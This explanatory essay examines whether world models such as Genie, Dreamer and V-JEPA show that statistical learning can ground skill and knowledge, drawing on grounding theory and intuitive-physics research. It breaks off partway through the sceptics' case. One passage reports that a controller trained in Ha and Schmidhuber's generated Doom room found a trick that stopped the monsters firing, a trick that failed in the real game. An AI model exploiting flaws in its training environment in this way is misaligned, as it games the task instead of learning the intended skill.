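# Do Temporally Consistent World Models Show That Skill and Knowledge Can Be Represented Statistically?

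## What the claim says and how world models work

A world model is a machine-learning system that predicts how an environment changes, usually in response to an action. Some world models work like video games. A person types a description of a place and presses keys to move through it, and the system generates each image as they go. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced one such model, Genie 3, in August 2025. In one demonstration clip, a pair of hands rolls blue paint onto a wall and the view turns away. When it turns back, the stripes are still in the right places, according to TechRadar's *Watch this* and, in much the same words, Heise's *Genie 3*. No programmer wrote a rule that paint stays where someone puts it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain in *Genie 3* that the system creates its worlds frame by frame, without the explicit three-dimensional representation that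 some other methods depend on, so there is no stored wall behind the picture.

Some researchers hold that temporally consistent world models show that a statistical model can capture skill and knowledge, and that predicting physical dynamics grounds this knowledge in the world. Others regard this as unproven, because a simulation can look consistent without tracking hidden states, physical laws or causes. They disagree partly because "world model" can refer to several kinds of system and "can be represented statistically" can mean several things.

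### Statistical models and rollouts

A statistical model is a probability distribution over possible data or outcomes, with parameters fitted to examples. A simple model of how high a ball rebounds is a bell curve over heights, with two parameters, its centre and its width. Fitting the model means adjusting both to make the recorded rebounds as probable as possible. In practice, a program minimises the negative logarithm of the model's probability for those rebounds. If the width is fixed, this is equivalent to minimising the squared error.

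In the strict sense, a world model is a statistical model of p(next state | state, action), the probability of each possible next state given the present state and an action. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, takes the formula from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. "State" here means a complete description of the situation, including every object, position and velocity. An agent inside the world never sees the state itself, only observations such as the pixels of a camera image. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) bases its account of the field on this distinction between states and observations. Because they lack the full state, learned models mostly work with a latent state, an internal summary of the situation from which the model predicts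 what comes next. In practice the term "world model" is used more loosely, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict.

A ball makes the formula concrete. Drop it from 0.80 metres, round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, and make one prediction every tenth of a second. The state is two numbers, the height y and the upward velocity v. In the air, the most probable next height is y + 0.1v − 0.05 and the most probable next velocity is v − 1. At the floor the ball first reverses its velocity and keeps three quarters of it. Suppose a model has learned these rules from recordings. Feeding each prediction back in to produce the next gives:

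| Time (s) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height (m) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Velocity (m/s) | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Such a chain is called a rollout, while Oh uses "trajectory" only for a sequence from the real environment. A full world model would output a spread of heights around each value and draw one at random, so two rollouts from the same start would slowly drift apart. An action changes the prediction. If someone taps the ball at 0.2 seconds and adds 2 metres per second upward, the next predicted height is 0.55 metres instead of 0.35. The tap is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside rather than only observing its value.

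The table shows two difficulties that every real system faces. First, a single image doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The ball is at the same height at 0.6 seconds, when it is rising, and at 0.8 seconds, when it is falling. A model given only the latest image could do no better than divide its probability between next heights of 0.45 and 0.25, so it needs some record of the past. Second, errors compound. If the fitted model keeps 80 per cent of the speed at each bounce where the real ball keeps 75, its first rebound is 14 per cent too high and its third is 47 per cent too high.

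### Models that generate the next frame

The first Genie, which Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, describe in detail, works directly on video. It has three parts:

- A tokenizer compresses each frame into a grid of discrete codes, or tokens, from a vocabulary of 1,024.
- A latent action model supplies the missing controls, since videos from the internet come without a record of which buttons the player pressed. In training, this network receives the past frames and the next frame and has to squeeze the difference between them into one of only eight codes. A second network must then rebuild the next frame from the past frames and that code. The code therefore ends up standing for whatever changed most, such as a jump or a step to the left.
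- A dynamics model takes the tokens of past frames plus an action code and outputs probabilities for the tokens of the next frame.

When someone plays, their choice among the eight codes replaces the inferred one. The dynamics model produces new tokens, a decoder turns them into a picture, and the tokens become part of the history used in the next step.

Training adjusts the dynamics model to minimise cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives a loss of 4.6. The loss has no term for paint, gravity or walls. If the network learns a regularity from its 30,000 hours of platform-game video, it does so because the regularity helps it predict tokens.

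In this design, the network's memory consists of the past frames it can still take as input. For the first Genie that was 16 frames at 10 frames per second, or 1.6 seconds, which Bruce and colleagues name as an obstacle to consistent worlds. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) kept the frame-by-frame scheme but changed the predictor to a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise step by step into a clean frame, in this case a compressed one. Its worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute. Genie 3 runs at 24 frames per second for a few minutes, with a visual memory that reaches back about one minute. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call its consistency "emergent", meaning that it arose from training without a dedicated mechanism. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that Google announced a successor, Genie 4,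 in October 2026, and that only selected testers can use it so far.

This offers a modest explanation of the painted wall. If the hands turned away for only a few seconds, the frames that showed the stripes were still available to the network. Using them is hard, because the network must find the right frames and redraw their content from a new angle many times per second. But the system could do this without keeping a lasting record of the wall.

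### Models that predict in a latent space

Images contain many details that no one can predict and few people need. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the precise location of each blade of grass in a field. A model that must output every pixel has to predict these details too. Other models predict the next latent state instead, and either skip pixels only during rollouts or never generate them.

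Dreamer, a series of game-playing and robot-control agents, does not generate images during rollouts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents a version whose model keeps a code z for the current image and a recurrent state h that carries the past forward. In each training step, a network computes the new h from the old h, the old z and the last action. A predictor uses only the new h to output a distribution over the new z, while an encoder that also receives the new image outputs its own distribution over z. A decoder then reconstructs the image from h and z, and other small networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

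The loss adds the errors of those final predictions to the distance between the two distributions over z. It includes the distance twice, once at full weight to pull the predictor towards the encoder, and once at a tenth of that weight to pull the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. The encoder could make its codes easy to predict by leaving out nearly all information about the image. Two things discourage this: the codes must contain enough information to reconstruct the image, and the distance stops counting towards the loss below a set threshold.

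Dreamer simulates a future without the encoder or any new images. It draws z from the predictor, updates h, takes another action and repeats. Its memory is therefore in h, a fixed-size set of numbers that the network overwrites at every step. In the ball example, h would have to contain the ball's velocity. Researchers can check whether it does with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity.

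Joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, are trained without reconstruction. V-JEPA 2 hides parts of a video clip, encodes the rest, and predicts the code of the hidden parts. It minimises the absolute difference between the predicted code and the one that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the whole clip. If the encoder mapped every video to the same code, this difference would be zero but the model would be useless. To prevent this collapse, the copy is updated slowly and no training signal flows back through it. This stage uses no action data. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a second predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video to predict the code of the next frame from earlier frames, arm positions and commands. Its loss adds two errors: one from predicting each step from the true code, and one from running the model on its own output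 for two steps. The predictor's memory is again a window, here of 16 frames covering four seconds.

A JEPA may not be a statistical model in the strict sense. V-JEPA outputs a single predicted code rather than a distribution over codes. *VJEPA* (2026) points this out and proposes a variant with an explicit distribution over future latent states. The absolute difference between V-JEPA's predicted and target codes can be read as a negative log-probability, up to constants, under a Laplace distribution of fixed width, much as squared error corresponds to a bell curve. But the system also learns the target codes, so the result is not the probability of any observation. This matters little for most of the dispute, because critics who doubt that fitting parameters to data can yield knowledge have the same doubt about both versions.

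The two designs have also converged. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, whose tokenizer trains on reconstruction, like Genie's. Its dynamics model recovers clean latent codes from noisy ones, given the player's actions, and uses a 9.6-second context window instead of the recurrent state in earlier versions.

### From Craik to the learned simulator

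The idea is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and try out alternatives on it before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea through SHRDLU, a late-1960s program that answered questions about a hand-coded world of blocks, to the late 1980s, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave up on such models because "the world is its own best model". In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture combined learning a model, planning and acting in one loop, and Jürgen Schmidhuber paired a neural network that predicts with another that acts. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, revived that pairing with newer tools, and their paper is the starting point for most of the systems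 above. They trained one network to compress game images into short codes and a second to output a probability distribution over the next code, given the current code, the action and the network's recurrent state. A controller with 867 parameters then chose the actions.

In the best-known experiment from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller to dodge monsters' fireballs in a room from the video game Doom. The controller practised only in a version of the room generated by the predictive network, yet it survived 1,092 time steps on average in the real game, where 750 counts as solving the task. The generated room visibly got the number of monsters wrong and sometimes produced events that the game's rules forbid. In early runs, the controller found a way of moving in the generated room that stopped the monsters from ever firing.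 At the lowest setting for randomness in the model's predictions, controllers survived about 2,086 steps in the generated room and 193 in the real one, slightly worse than random play at 210. Practice transferred to the real game only after the researchers made the generated room random enough that such tricks stopped working.

### Consistency, persistence and correctness

The Doom room was good enough to practise in, but it tracked the number of monsters poorly. A single word such as "realistic" hides this difference, so it helps to distinguish three properties.

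*Temporal consistency* means that objects and scenes keep their identity and appearance, and change smoothly, across a rollout. A viewer can judge it by eye.

*Hidden-state persistence* means that things continue to exist and change as they should while out of view, and that those changes show when they are seen again. If a screen hides the ball from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, the ball should reappear at 0.25 metres, moving upward. A system that redraws it at 0.60 metres, where it was last visible, has preserved its appearance but failed to keep track of its state.

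*Physical correctness* means that measured quantities in a rollout obey the laws that apply to the scene. The model that keeps 80 per cent of the ball's speed fails only on physical correctness. Its ball never flickers or vanishes, and few people would notice the error without measuring it.

The painted wall is good evidence of temporal consistency. It is the easiest test of persistence, because dry paint doesn't change while out of view, so copying the old frames and tracking a hidden state produce the same picture. It is almost no evidence of physical correctness. The Shanghai team make the related point that video generators may produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if they fail to preserve hidden state and causal structure.

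### Three claims in one sentence

"Skill and knowledge can be represented statistically" can mean at least three things. The expressibility claim is that some statistical model could encode a given skill or body of knowledge. The learnability claim is that training on data people can get would produce such a model. The sufficiency claim is that a system with such a model thereby has the skill or knowledge. Expressibility does not guarantee learnability, and neither guarantees sufficiency.

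Showing that a neural network can express a skill is nearly trivial if the skill is described as a function from histories to action probabilities. Juggling, for example, becomes a rule that takes everything the juggler has seen, felt and done so far (the history) and gives a probability for each possible next movement. Neural networks can approximate practically any function. The classical result, which *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025) restates, is that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error, some network with one hidden layer and enough units stays within that margin on every input in the set. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) extends the result to transformers, the type of network behind Genie and most language models, and to functions that turn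 one sequence into another. So if the margin is 0.001, some transformer matches the juggler's probability for every movement to within a thousandth, in every situation the set covers.

The conditions are real, but they give a critic only weak grounds for objection. Some skills involve abrupt switches, which break continuity. But sensors have finite precision and a performance has finite length, so the number of distinct histories is finite, and a table with one row per history would represent the skill exactly. The same argument applies to knowledge of how things move, since p(next state | state, action) is also a map. To reject expressibility, a critic has to deny that the skill is a map of this kind.

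The table also shows that this gives the other side little support. A single black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2^10,000 forms, a number with over 3,000 digits, and a history contains many images, so no one could ever fill in the rows. Universal approximation concerns what *Generalizable autoregressive modeling of time series through functional narratives* (2024) calls the "feasibility or existence" of a network. It doesn't establish how many examples training would need, or whether training would find the right parameters even with all of them. The dispute is therefore mainly about learnability and sufficiency.

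Whether a model can learn a skill from data is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ from one skill to the next. The hard cases are out-of-distribution ones, which differ systematically from the training data. A model fitted to balls on a wooden floor may have learned how bouncing works, or only that this ball keeps three quarters of its speed on this floor, and both versions would score equally well until tested on another surface, such as carpet. Interventions raise a similar worry, because players in recorded videos press buttons for reasons, and a model can learn to treat those reasons as effects of the button presses. The painted wall is some evidence of learnability, because the approximation theorems did not imply that this kind of training would produce a wall that persists when the viewer looks away and back.

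Sufficiency is harder to test. A world model predicts the outcome of an action but does not choose one, so even a perfect model of a ball in flight does not amount to the ability to catch it. Ha and Schmidhuber also needed a tiny controller to choose actions. One can answer that the controller is a statistical model too, and that the two together make up the skill. That leaves open whether know-how, the practical ability to do something well even if one cannot explain how, is anything more than the right probabilities over movements. For knowledge, the corresponding problem is grounding, which is the question of what makes an internal representation be about something in the world. Some number inside the network may rise and fall with the height of the ball. Those who think prediction provides grounding hold that the number is about the ball because training on what balls actually do produced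 this correlation. Their opponents can accept every measurement of the correlation and still ask why it should amount to meaning, so better predictions alone will not settle the disagreement.

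## The case that world models give statistical knowledge a foundation

Supporters have an answer to the question of why a correlation inside a network should amount to meaning. They hold that a network becomes good at prediction by building a stand-in for whatever produces its data, and that a stand-in built under constant correction from the world is about the world. Different researchers stress different parts of this. Put together, the argument runs:

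1. A system of limited size can predict sensory data over long spans only if it encodes the objects and dynamics that produce the data.
2. Training can produce such a system by statistics alone, by adjusting parameters until the recorded data become more probable.
3. The system's latent states are tied to the world, because things in the world caused the data and prediction error corrects the states when they lead to a wrong forecast.
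4. A state tied to something in this way is about that thing, so the latent states are grounded.
5. Grounded states give the system something on which to build knowledge.

The opening premise rests on the idea that knowing the rule behind data makes it possible to store the data in fewer bits. Suppose someone films 1,000 drops of a ball from different heights and records ten heights per drop, using ten bits for each. Storing the readings one by one takes 100,000 bits. Someone who knows how the ball falls and bounces can instead store the 1,000 starting heights (10,000 bits), the rule (perhaps a few hundred bits) and a small correction for each of the other 9,000 readings. At three bits per correction, the total is a little over 37,000 bits, and the saving grows with every new drop. Cross-entropy loss measures this kind of encoded length, so training that lowers it rewards a network for finding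 the rule.

This is a good reason to expect some structure inside a trained network, but "only" is too strong. Freeborn (2026) points out in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that shortcuts also compress data. If all the bouncy balls in the recordings happened to be red, the rule "red things bounce" would save bits. Long predictions should expose such shortcuts because errors compound, but training often doesn't require them. The first Genie learned to predict the next frame, and V-JEPA 2's robot predictor ran on its own output for only two steps.

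### LeCun, Li and Google DeepMind

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, left to found AMI, a company that builds world models. He argues for these models on the grounds that a system can plan if it can predict the consequences of its possible actions. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports that LeCun made this case in Paris by saying that a small child learns more about the world just by looking around than the largest chatbot learns from everything written on the internet.

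Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, emphasizes space. World Labs says that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", such as how light falls on a surface and how objects respond to force. On this view, language is an abstraction of the world and pixels are a projection of it, and a model has to learn the geometry and dynamics behind both.

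Google DeepMind's version of the argument is more practical. When Parker-Holder and Fruchter announced Genie 3, they described world models as a stepping stone to artificial general intelligence, because agents could train in an unlimited range of simulated environments. It also requires less of the model. An agent that practises in a generated warehouse needs habits that work in a real one, and it can acquire them whether or not the model's internal states represent anything. The risk is that the agent learns tricks that work only in the simulation, as the controller did in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment.

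The three disagree most over whether models should reconstruct pixels. LeCun holds that reconstructing images is never the right training objective, because it wastes a network's capacity on details of light and texture. This weakens the comparison to the child, at least if the comparison is about quantity, because if most of what reaches the eye is detail that a good model should discard, the amount of it is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that exact reconstruction shouldn't be the ultimate goal but defends it as a check on what the compressed representation has lost. If an encoder dropped the spin of a ball, a JEPA would register no error, because the target code would lack the spin too, but a decoder would redraw the markings on the ball incorrectly.

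Li objects to pixels for another reason. World Labs sorts world models into renderers, which output images, simulators, which output states, and planners, which output actions. It classes Genie 3 as a renderer, which "produces what a viewer would see, not what is". The buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but lose their structure when someone tries to drive between them. World Labs' product, Marble, outputs a three-dimensional scene along with collision meshes, which are surfaces that a conventional physics engine can use to calculate which objects are touching.

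Li, one of the best-known advocates of world models, denies that Genie 3 has any explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. Anyone who cites its consistent worlds as evidence for the argument therefore has to answer Li as well as the sceptics. The best answer comes from the Shanghai team, who object that the taxonomy sorts models by their outputs and doesn't show what they represent internally. The same internal model could produce an image, a list of positions or an action, depending on the request. World Labs itself thinks that much the same knowledge underlies all three functions. If so, Genie 3's pixel output doesn't settle whether it has an internal state behind the pixels. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internals or devise a test it couldn't pass without such a state.

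### Harnad's problem and the role of history

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, which asks how the symbols in a computer program could have a meaning of their own, rather than one that users read into them. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell his thought experiment in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry defines characters using more characters, so no amount of looking things up connects the word for "horse" to actual horses.

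Harnad proposed grounding symbols in the senses through "iconic" representations, which preserve the shape an object projects onto the senses, and "categorical" ones, which keep the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. He expected neural networks to be good at supplying both. A world model trained on video looks very much like what he proposed, which is one reason the grounding argument appeals to people.

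Coelho Mollo and Millière think the remedy fails because it links words to image codes without explaining what makes an image code about horses. They distinguish this link between representations from referential grounding, in which a representation picks out something in the world. Drawing on theories of how brain states represent, they give two conditions for referential grounding. The state must carry information about the thing it represents, perhaps through a long causal chain, and evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because it carried that information.

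The history matters because it makes error possible. A heart thumps as well as pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. A heart that thumps without pumping has therefore failed. Suppose a number in a latent state rises with the height of a ball, but also rises when the ball's shadow lengthens. Correlation alone gives no basis for calling any of its values an error. But if training kept the number because height helped to predict the next frame, its function is to track height, and it misrepresents the height when a long shadow raises it.

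This is a more careful version of the supporters' own reasoning. Causal contact meets the first condition, and correction by prediction error is a candidate for the second. But it also implies that temporal consistency can't establish grounding by itself, which supporters may not welcome. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained language model whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a trained one. It would produce the same text, but on their account it would represent nothing. By the same reasoning, an accidental copy of Genie 3 would represent nothing either, though it would keep its paint on the wall just as well. Temporal consistency at most supports the premise that the network encodes what produced its data, and the rest of the case for grounding has to rest on the training history.

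### Whether video supplies what text lacks

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text alone can be enough to get a system out of the position of Harnad's dictionary reader, though many people think it takes video. People who live in the world write the text, so a causal chain runs from the world through them to the model. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, so their thoughts about it depend on such a chain too. Fine-tuning provides the history of selection. Developers fine-tune chatbots partly for factual accuracy, which depends on how things are, so some states survive the fine-tuning because they help to produce true answers.

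More tentatively, they extend this to models trained only to predict text. There are vastly more ways to describe a situation than situations, so keeping track of the situation is an efficient way to predict the words. They find this most plausible for narrow domains such as board games. They also cite an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave the language model GPT-3 a few colour names with their red, green and blue values, then asked for the values of other colours. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that it had already learned much of the structure of colour space from the way people use colour words. The case for text rests on the same compression argument as the case for video, so someone who relies on that argument for video can hardly reject it for text.

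Training on images doesn't guarantee grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, has grounded states, because the matching task doesn't select for tracking the world beyond what the matching requires. A robot body doesn't guarantee grounding either. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller moves the robot. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the body adds nothing to the model's grounding.

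Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider an imaginary model close to an ideal world model. It trains on complete recordings of what people see, hear and do, and learns to predict the next clip. Like a language model, it has access only to data that people generated through their own interactions with the world. It has far more information about how things look and what actions lead to than a language model does, but they consider this a difference of degree.

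A world model trained to predict video falls somewhere between CLIP and the board-game case. When the next frame depends on something the current frame doesn't show, such as a ball's velocity, training favors a state that tracks it. Training favors such a state much less when copying an old frame is enough, as with the painted wall. What the states track also depends on the source of the video. The first Genie was trained on video of platform games, so any grounded states it has are about those games, where a character may be able to change direction in mid-air.

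Training on action strengthens the case, as long as the results of those actions feed back into the network. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the robot's own body position and its actions. Some of these models' states are kept in training because they help choose actions that have the desired effect. Dreamer also fits this description within its games, since it learns to predict reward and act on those predictions. V-JEPA 2's robot predictor is a less clear case because, although its training data include actions, it learns from errors in predicted codes, not from whether the arm picked up the cup.

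Video does have the advantage of detail. A few minutes of footage can show a lot about how quickly a particular kind of ball slows down on a particular floor, which written descriptions barely cover. Video is therefore a better source for some kinds of knowledge, though it isn't the only source of grounding.

Cojocariu (2023) rejects the whole approach in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, arguing that organisms achieve grounding through encounters with a world that matters to them, and that simple minds do so without representing anything. If so, no training history will ground a network that has nothing at stake. A reader commenting on the 2026 post raises a different worry about PID controllers, simple devices that can hold a machine at a set speed. Engineers also tune these controllers' internal states to guide successful behaviour, so the reader asks why those states don't count as meaningful.

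Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer by accepting that a system needs little to have such meaning. They already hold that many simple biological systems have it, and that cells in the visual cortex represent edges without knowing anything about edges. But the less grounding requires, the less it supports a claim to knowledge. They say that grounded states are unlikely to be enough for knowledge or understanding, so the supporters' last premise needs its own argument.

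### From grounding to understanding

Freeborn offers something that could serve as one. The account, from April 2026, covers people, machines and even organisations, and treats understanding as a relation between a system and a particular property of some target. There are four conditions:

- Part of the system serves as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model systematically tracks the property without having merely memorised it.
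- Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model to the target. For a neural network these include the steps that turn a scene into inputs and outputs into predictions.
- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

The condition about memorising can be tested by changing features of the situation that don't affect the property. The prediction should stay about the same. For example, a prediction of how high a ball rebounds shouldn't change when the wallpaper does. Freeborn also treats understanding as a matter of degree. The more compactly the model captures the target, and the more such changes it withstands, the more the system understands.

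In one of Freeborn's experiments, a network went from memorising examples to following a rule. Its task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 and 5 give 2. It trained on 60 per cent of the 12,769 ordered pairs and soon answered nearly all of them correctly, while still failing on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. A frequency analysis of its output scores showed that they had come to depend mainly on the sum of the two numbers, as the rule requires. This supports the premise that statistics alone can produce more than a lookup table. However, the training method helped by penalising large parameters, which favours simple solutions. Earlier work had found that networks without this penalty go on memorising indefinitely.

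Another experiment, less favorable to the case, shows that a network can predict well within the range of its data without encoding the dynamics behind them. Freeborn trained two systems on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. The first learned the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It reproduced the recorded positions and filled in those between them, but it did not encode an orbit. The second had the main ideas of Brahe's successor Johannes Kepler built in, including an elliptical path around the Sun, and only had to find the numbers. It arrived at an eccentricity (a measure of how far the ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096, compared with the modern value of 0.093, and the correct year of 687 days. The designer had supplied the dynamics, and Freeborn leaves open whether a larger network with more data might find the ellipse unaided.

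Freeborn concludes from these and two other examples that deep-learning systems often understand, but in a fractured way. They capture many real, local regularities but seldom unite them under a few general principles. For example, one study found that language models do arithmetic using a "bag of heuristics" that works for many sums but fails to generalise fully.

Applied to world models, the account replaces the question of whether a system "understands physics" with smaller questions about particular properties. A system might understand that paint stays where someone puts it but not how much speed a ball loses when it bounces. The smaller questions are more useful, and they fit the supporters' claim reasonably well, since a statistical model could track each property. But the account doesn't close the gap in the supporters' argument. Freeborn assumes that internal states can be about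 things and leaves it to others to say how. The four conditions also don't require the system to predict the results of interventions, which Freeborn reserves for a stronger kind of understanding. A critic who thinks that real understanding includes understanding causes can accept that a world model meets all four conditions and still deny that it really understands.

### Physical simulation in people

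Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people's physical common sense is a kind of probabilistic simulation. If they are right, it is harder to deny that such a simulation can amount to knowledge. In one experiment, people looked at a tower of blocks and judged whether it would fall and, if so, in which direction. In others, they saw red and green blocks stacked on a table, learned where something would strike the table, and judged whether more red or more green blocks would fall off.

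The researchers compared the answers with those of a model that works by repeated sampling. In each run, the model starts from the positions of the blocks, shifts them slightly at random to reflect the imprecision of human sight, and uses the laws of mechanics to simulate what happens next. Its estimate of the probability of a fall is the share of runs in which the tower falls.

For example, a tower might have two blocks, each ten centimetres wide, with the upper one sticking out by four. The upper block's centre is one centimetre inside the edge of the lower block, so it will stay put. But if a viewer's sense of the upper block's position has a typical error (one standard deviation) of two centimetres, the centre falls beyond the edge in about 31 per cent of the runs. With an overhang of only one centimetre, the figure is about 2 per cent. Unlike a calculation with exact positions, the model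 explains why some stable towers look precarious.

People's answers were consistent with this model in both tasks. Later studies found a similar fit for catching a bouncing ball that disappears from view, and *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* extended the approach to liquids. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues add in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference* that people consider a range of possible futures, as when they see that one ball *almost* knocked another into a goal.

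The comparison with world models is limited. Battaglia and colleagues built their model with a standard software package for rigid-body physics rather than training it on video, and the noise made it probabilistic. If they are right, a probabilistic simulation can account for a body of human knowledge, but their result doesn't show that the simulation could be learned from pixels. The model also works with an explicit list of positions, which makes it a simulator in Li's sense and quite unlike Genie 3. And a good match with people's answers doesn't rule out other mechanisms. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* acknowledges that sufficiently general rules might do as well.

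In *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (2021), Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus, Ethan Ludwin-Peery and Todd Gureckis accept that something like simulation plays a role, but argue that simulation is both too weak and too strong as a general theory.

It is too weak because people can reach conclusions that simulation reaches slowly or not at all. In one study, people watched a ball bounce around a table and predicted whether it would hit a red or a green target first. The simulation model usually matched their guesses. But on some tables, people knew the answer much earlier than the model predicted, apparently because they noticed that the obstacles left only paths that led to the same target first. A simulation also needs a complete starting state and a suitable set of equations. Even finding an appropriate model can be difficult for everyday activities such as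 cutting with scissors, graters and saws, yet most people know how to use these tools.

The claim that people predict physical events with a single internal engine is too strong, because people make large, systematic errors that noise in perception doesn't explain. When researchers asked people to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string in mid-swing, many drawings were not roughly the right shape. People were much more accurate when they had to place a bucket to catch the weight. The physical situation is the same in both tasks, so a single engine should produce the same errors. Davis and colleagues infer that people use different mechanisms for different tasks.

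A study of tilted glasses supports them, though it also shows the value of simulation. If a narrow glass and a wide one are equally tall and contain water to the same height, the narrow one must be tilted further before it pours. In the study, 19 out of 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses got this wrong, while those who imagined tilting them did much better. People can evidently run simulations that contain knowledge they can't otherwise put into words, but they don't always do so.

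These findings give the grounding argument mixed support. The bucket and glasses examples suggest that some practical knowledge resides in a predictive model, as the argument requires. The bouncing ball and drawing examples suggest that human physical knowledge includes much else, so predicting dynamics step by step is unlikely to be its whole foundation. Supporters can reply that Davis and colleagues are criticising simulation, not statistics. A trained network doesn't have to calculate every bounce. It might also learn from examples that a ball with only one way out will leave that way, and the psychological evidence doesn't rule that out.

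## The case that the claim remains unproven

Nothing rules out a network that learns all this from examples, but sceptics can fairly ask for more than a possibility. They don't all ask for the same thing. People tend to lump together at least three views:

- The evidence so far doesn't establish that world models have skill or knowledge. Better evidence could.
- Statistical learning needs help. A system also needs structure that fitting parameters to data won't supply, such as symbols that combine according to rules, or a model of causes.
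- No statistical model could ever have the skill and knowledge of a person, however much data it gets.

The difference matters because evidence that answers one of these may not answer another. Someone who merely finds the case unproven should change their mind when a good enough experiment comes in. Calling the project impossible is much riskier, because it means claiming that no such experiment will ever succeed.

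### From low error to a model of the world

The supporters' argument starts from the idea that a good predictor must encode whatever produces its data. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) examines how AI researchers arrive at this idea. It quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that predicting the next token well shows a grasp of "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

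The inference has two steps. The first is the argument from compression, that a model with low error on unseen data must have found a compact summary of its training data. In the second, researchers take the most compact summary to be something like a simulation of the process behind the data. Learning theory lends some support to the first step, but it uses a technical measure of simplicity, such as the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, and critics dispute that measure's relevance. The step to a physical simulation is a further assumption. Freeborn's network learned to predict the position of Mars from the date, with low error for dates between the recorded ones, but it did not represent an orbit.

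Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also ask what would count against the idea that bigger models become more capable. In a modest version of the idea, error on unseen data falls as a power of the computing power used in training. Reported exponents run from −0.07 to −0.35, so ten times the computing power cuts the error by between 15 and 55 per cent. Researchers can test this, but a lower error does not by itself show what the model can do. In the ambitious version, new abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as the error falls. No result could refute this, because if an ability failed to appear, a bigger model might still develop it.

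Some of the sudden jumps may also come from how researchers measure performance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that language models' leaps in arithmetic disappeared when partly correct answers received credit. For example, a model that gets each digit right half the time gets a five-digit answer entirely right 3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per digit, the figure is 59 per cent, so steady progress on digits looks like a leap when only whole answers count.

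Supporters of world models can avoid this problem by naming in advance something the model should get right and a result that would show it hasn't, rather than calling a world's consistency emergent after they have seen it.

### Dominoes, proofs and Bohr's atom

Supporters hope to find, inside a network, a state for every object and a correct rule for how the states change. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even having both would not be enough for human-level understanding. They reject the sufficiency claim that a system understands the world if it has a world model, a claim they find in remarks by LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, among others. They don't deny that AI systems can understand the world, now or later.

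They also set video generators and systems like Genie aside, because producing plausible footage is different from tracking states internally. They grant the internal states that many critics of Genie 3 doubt.

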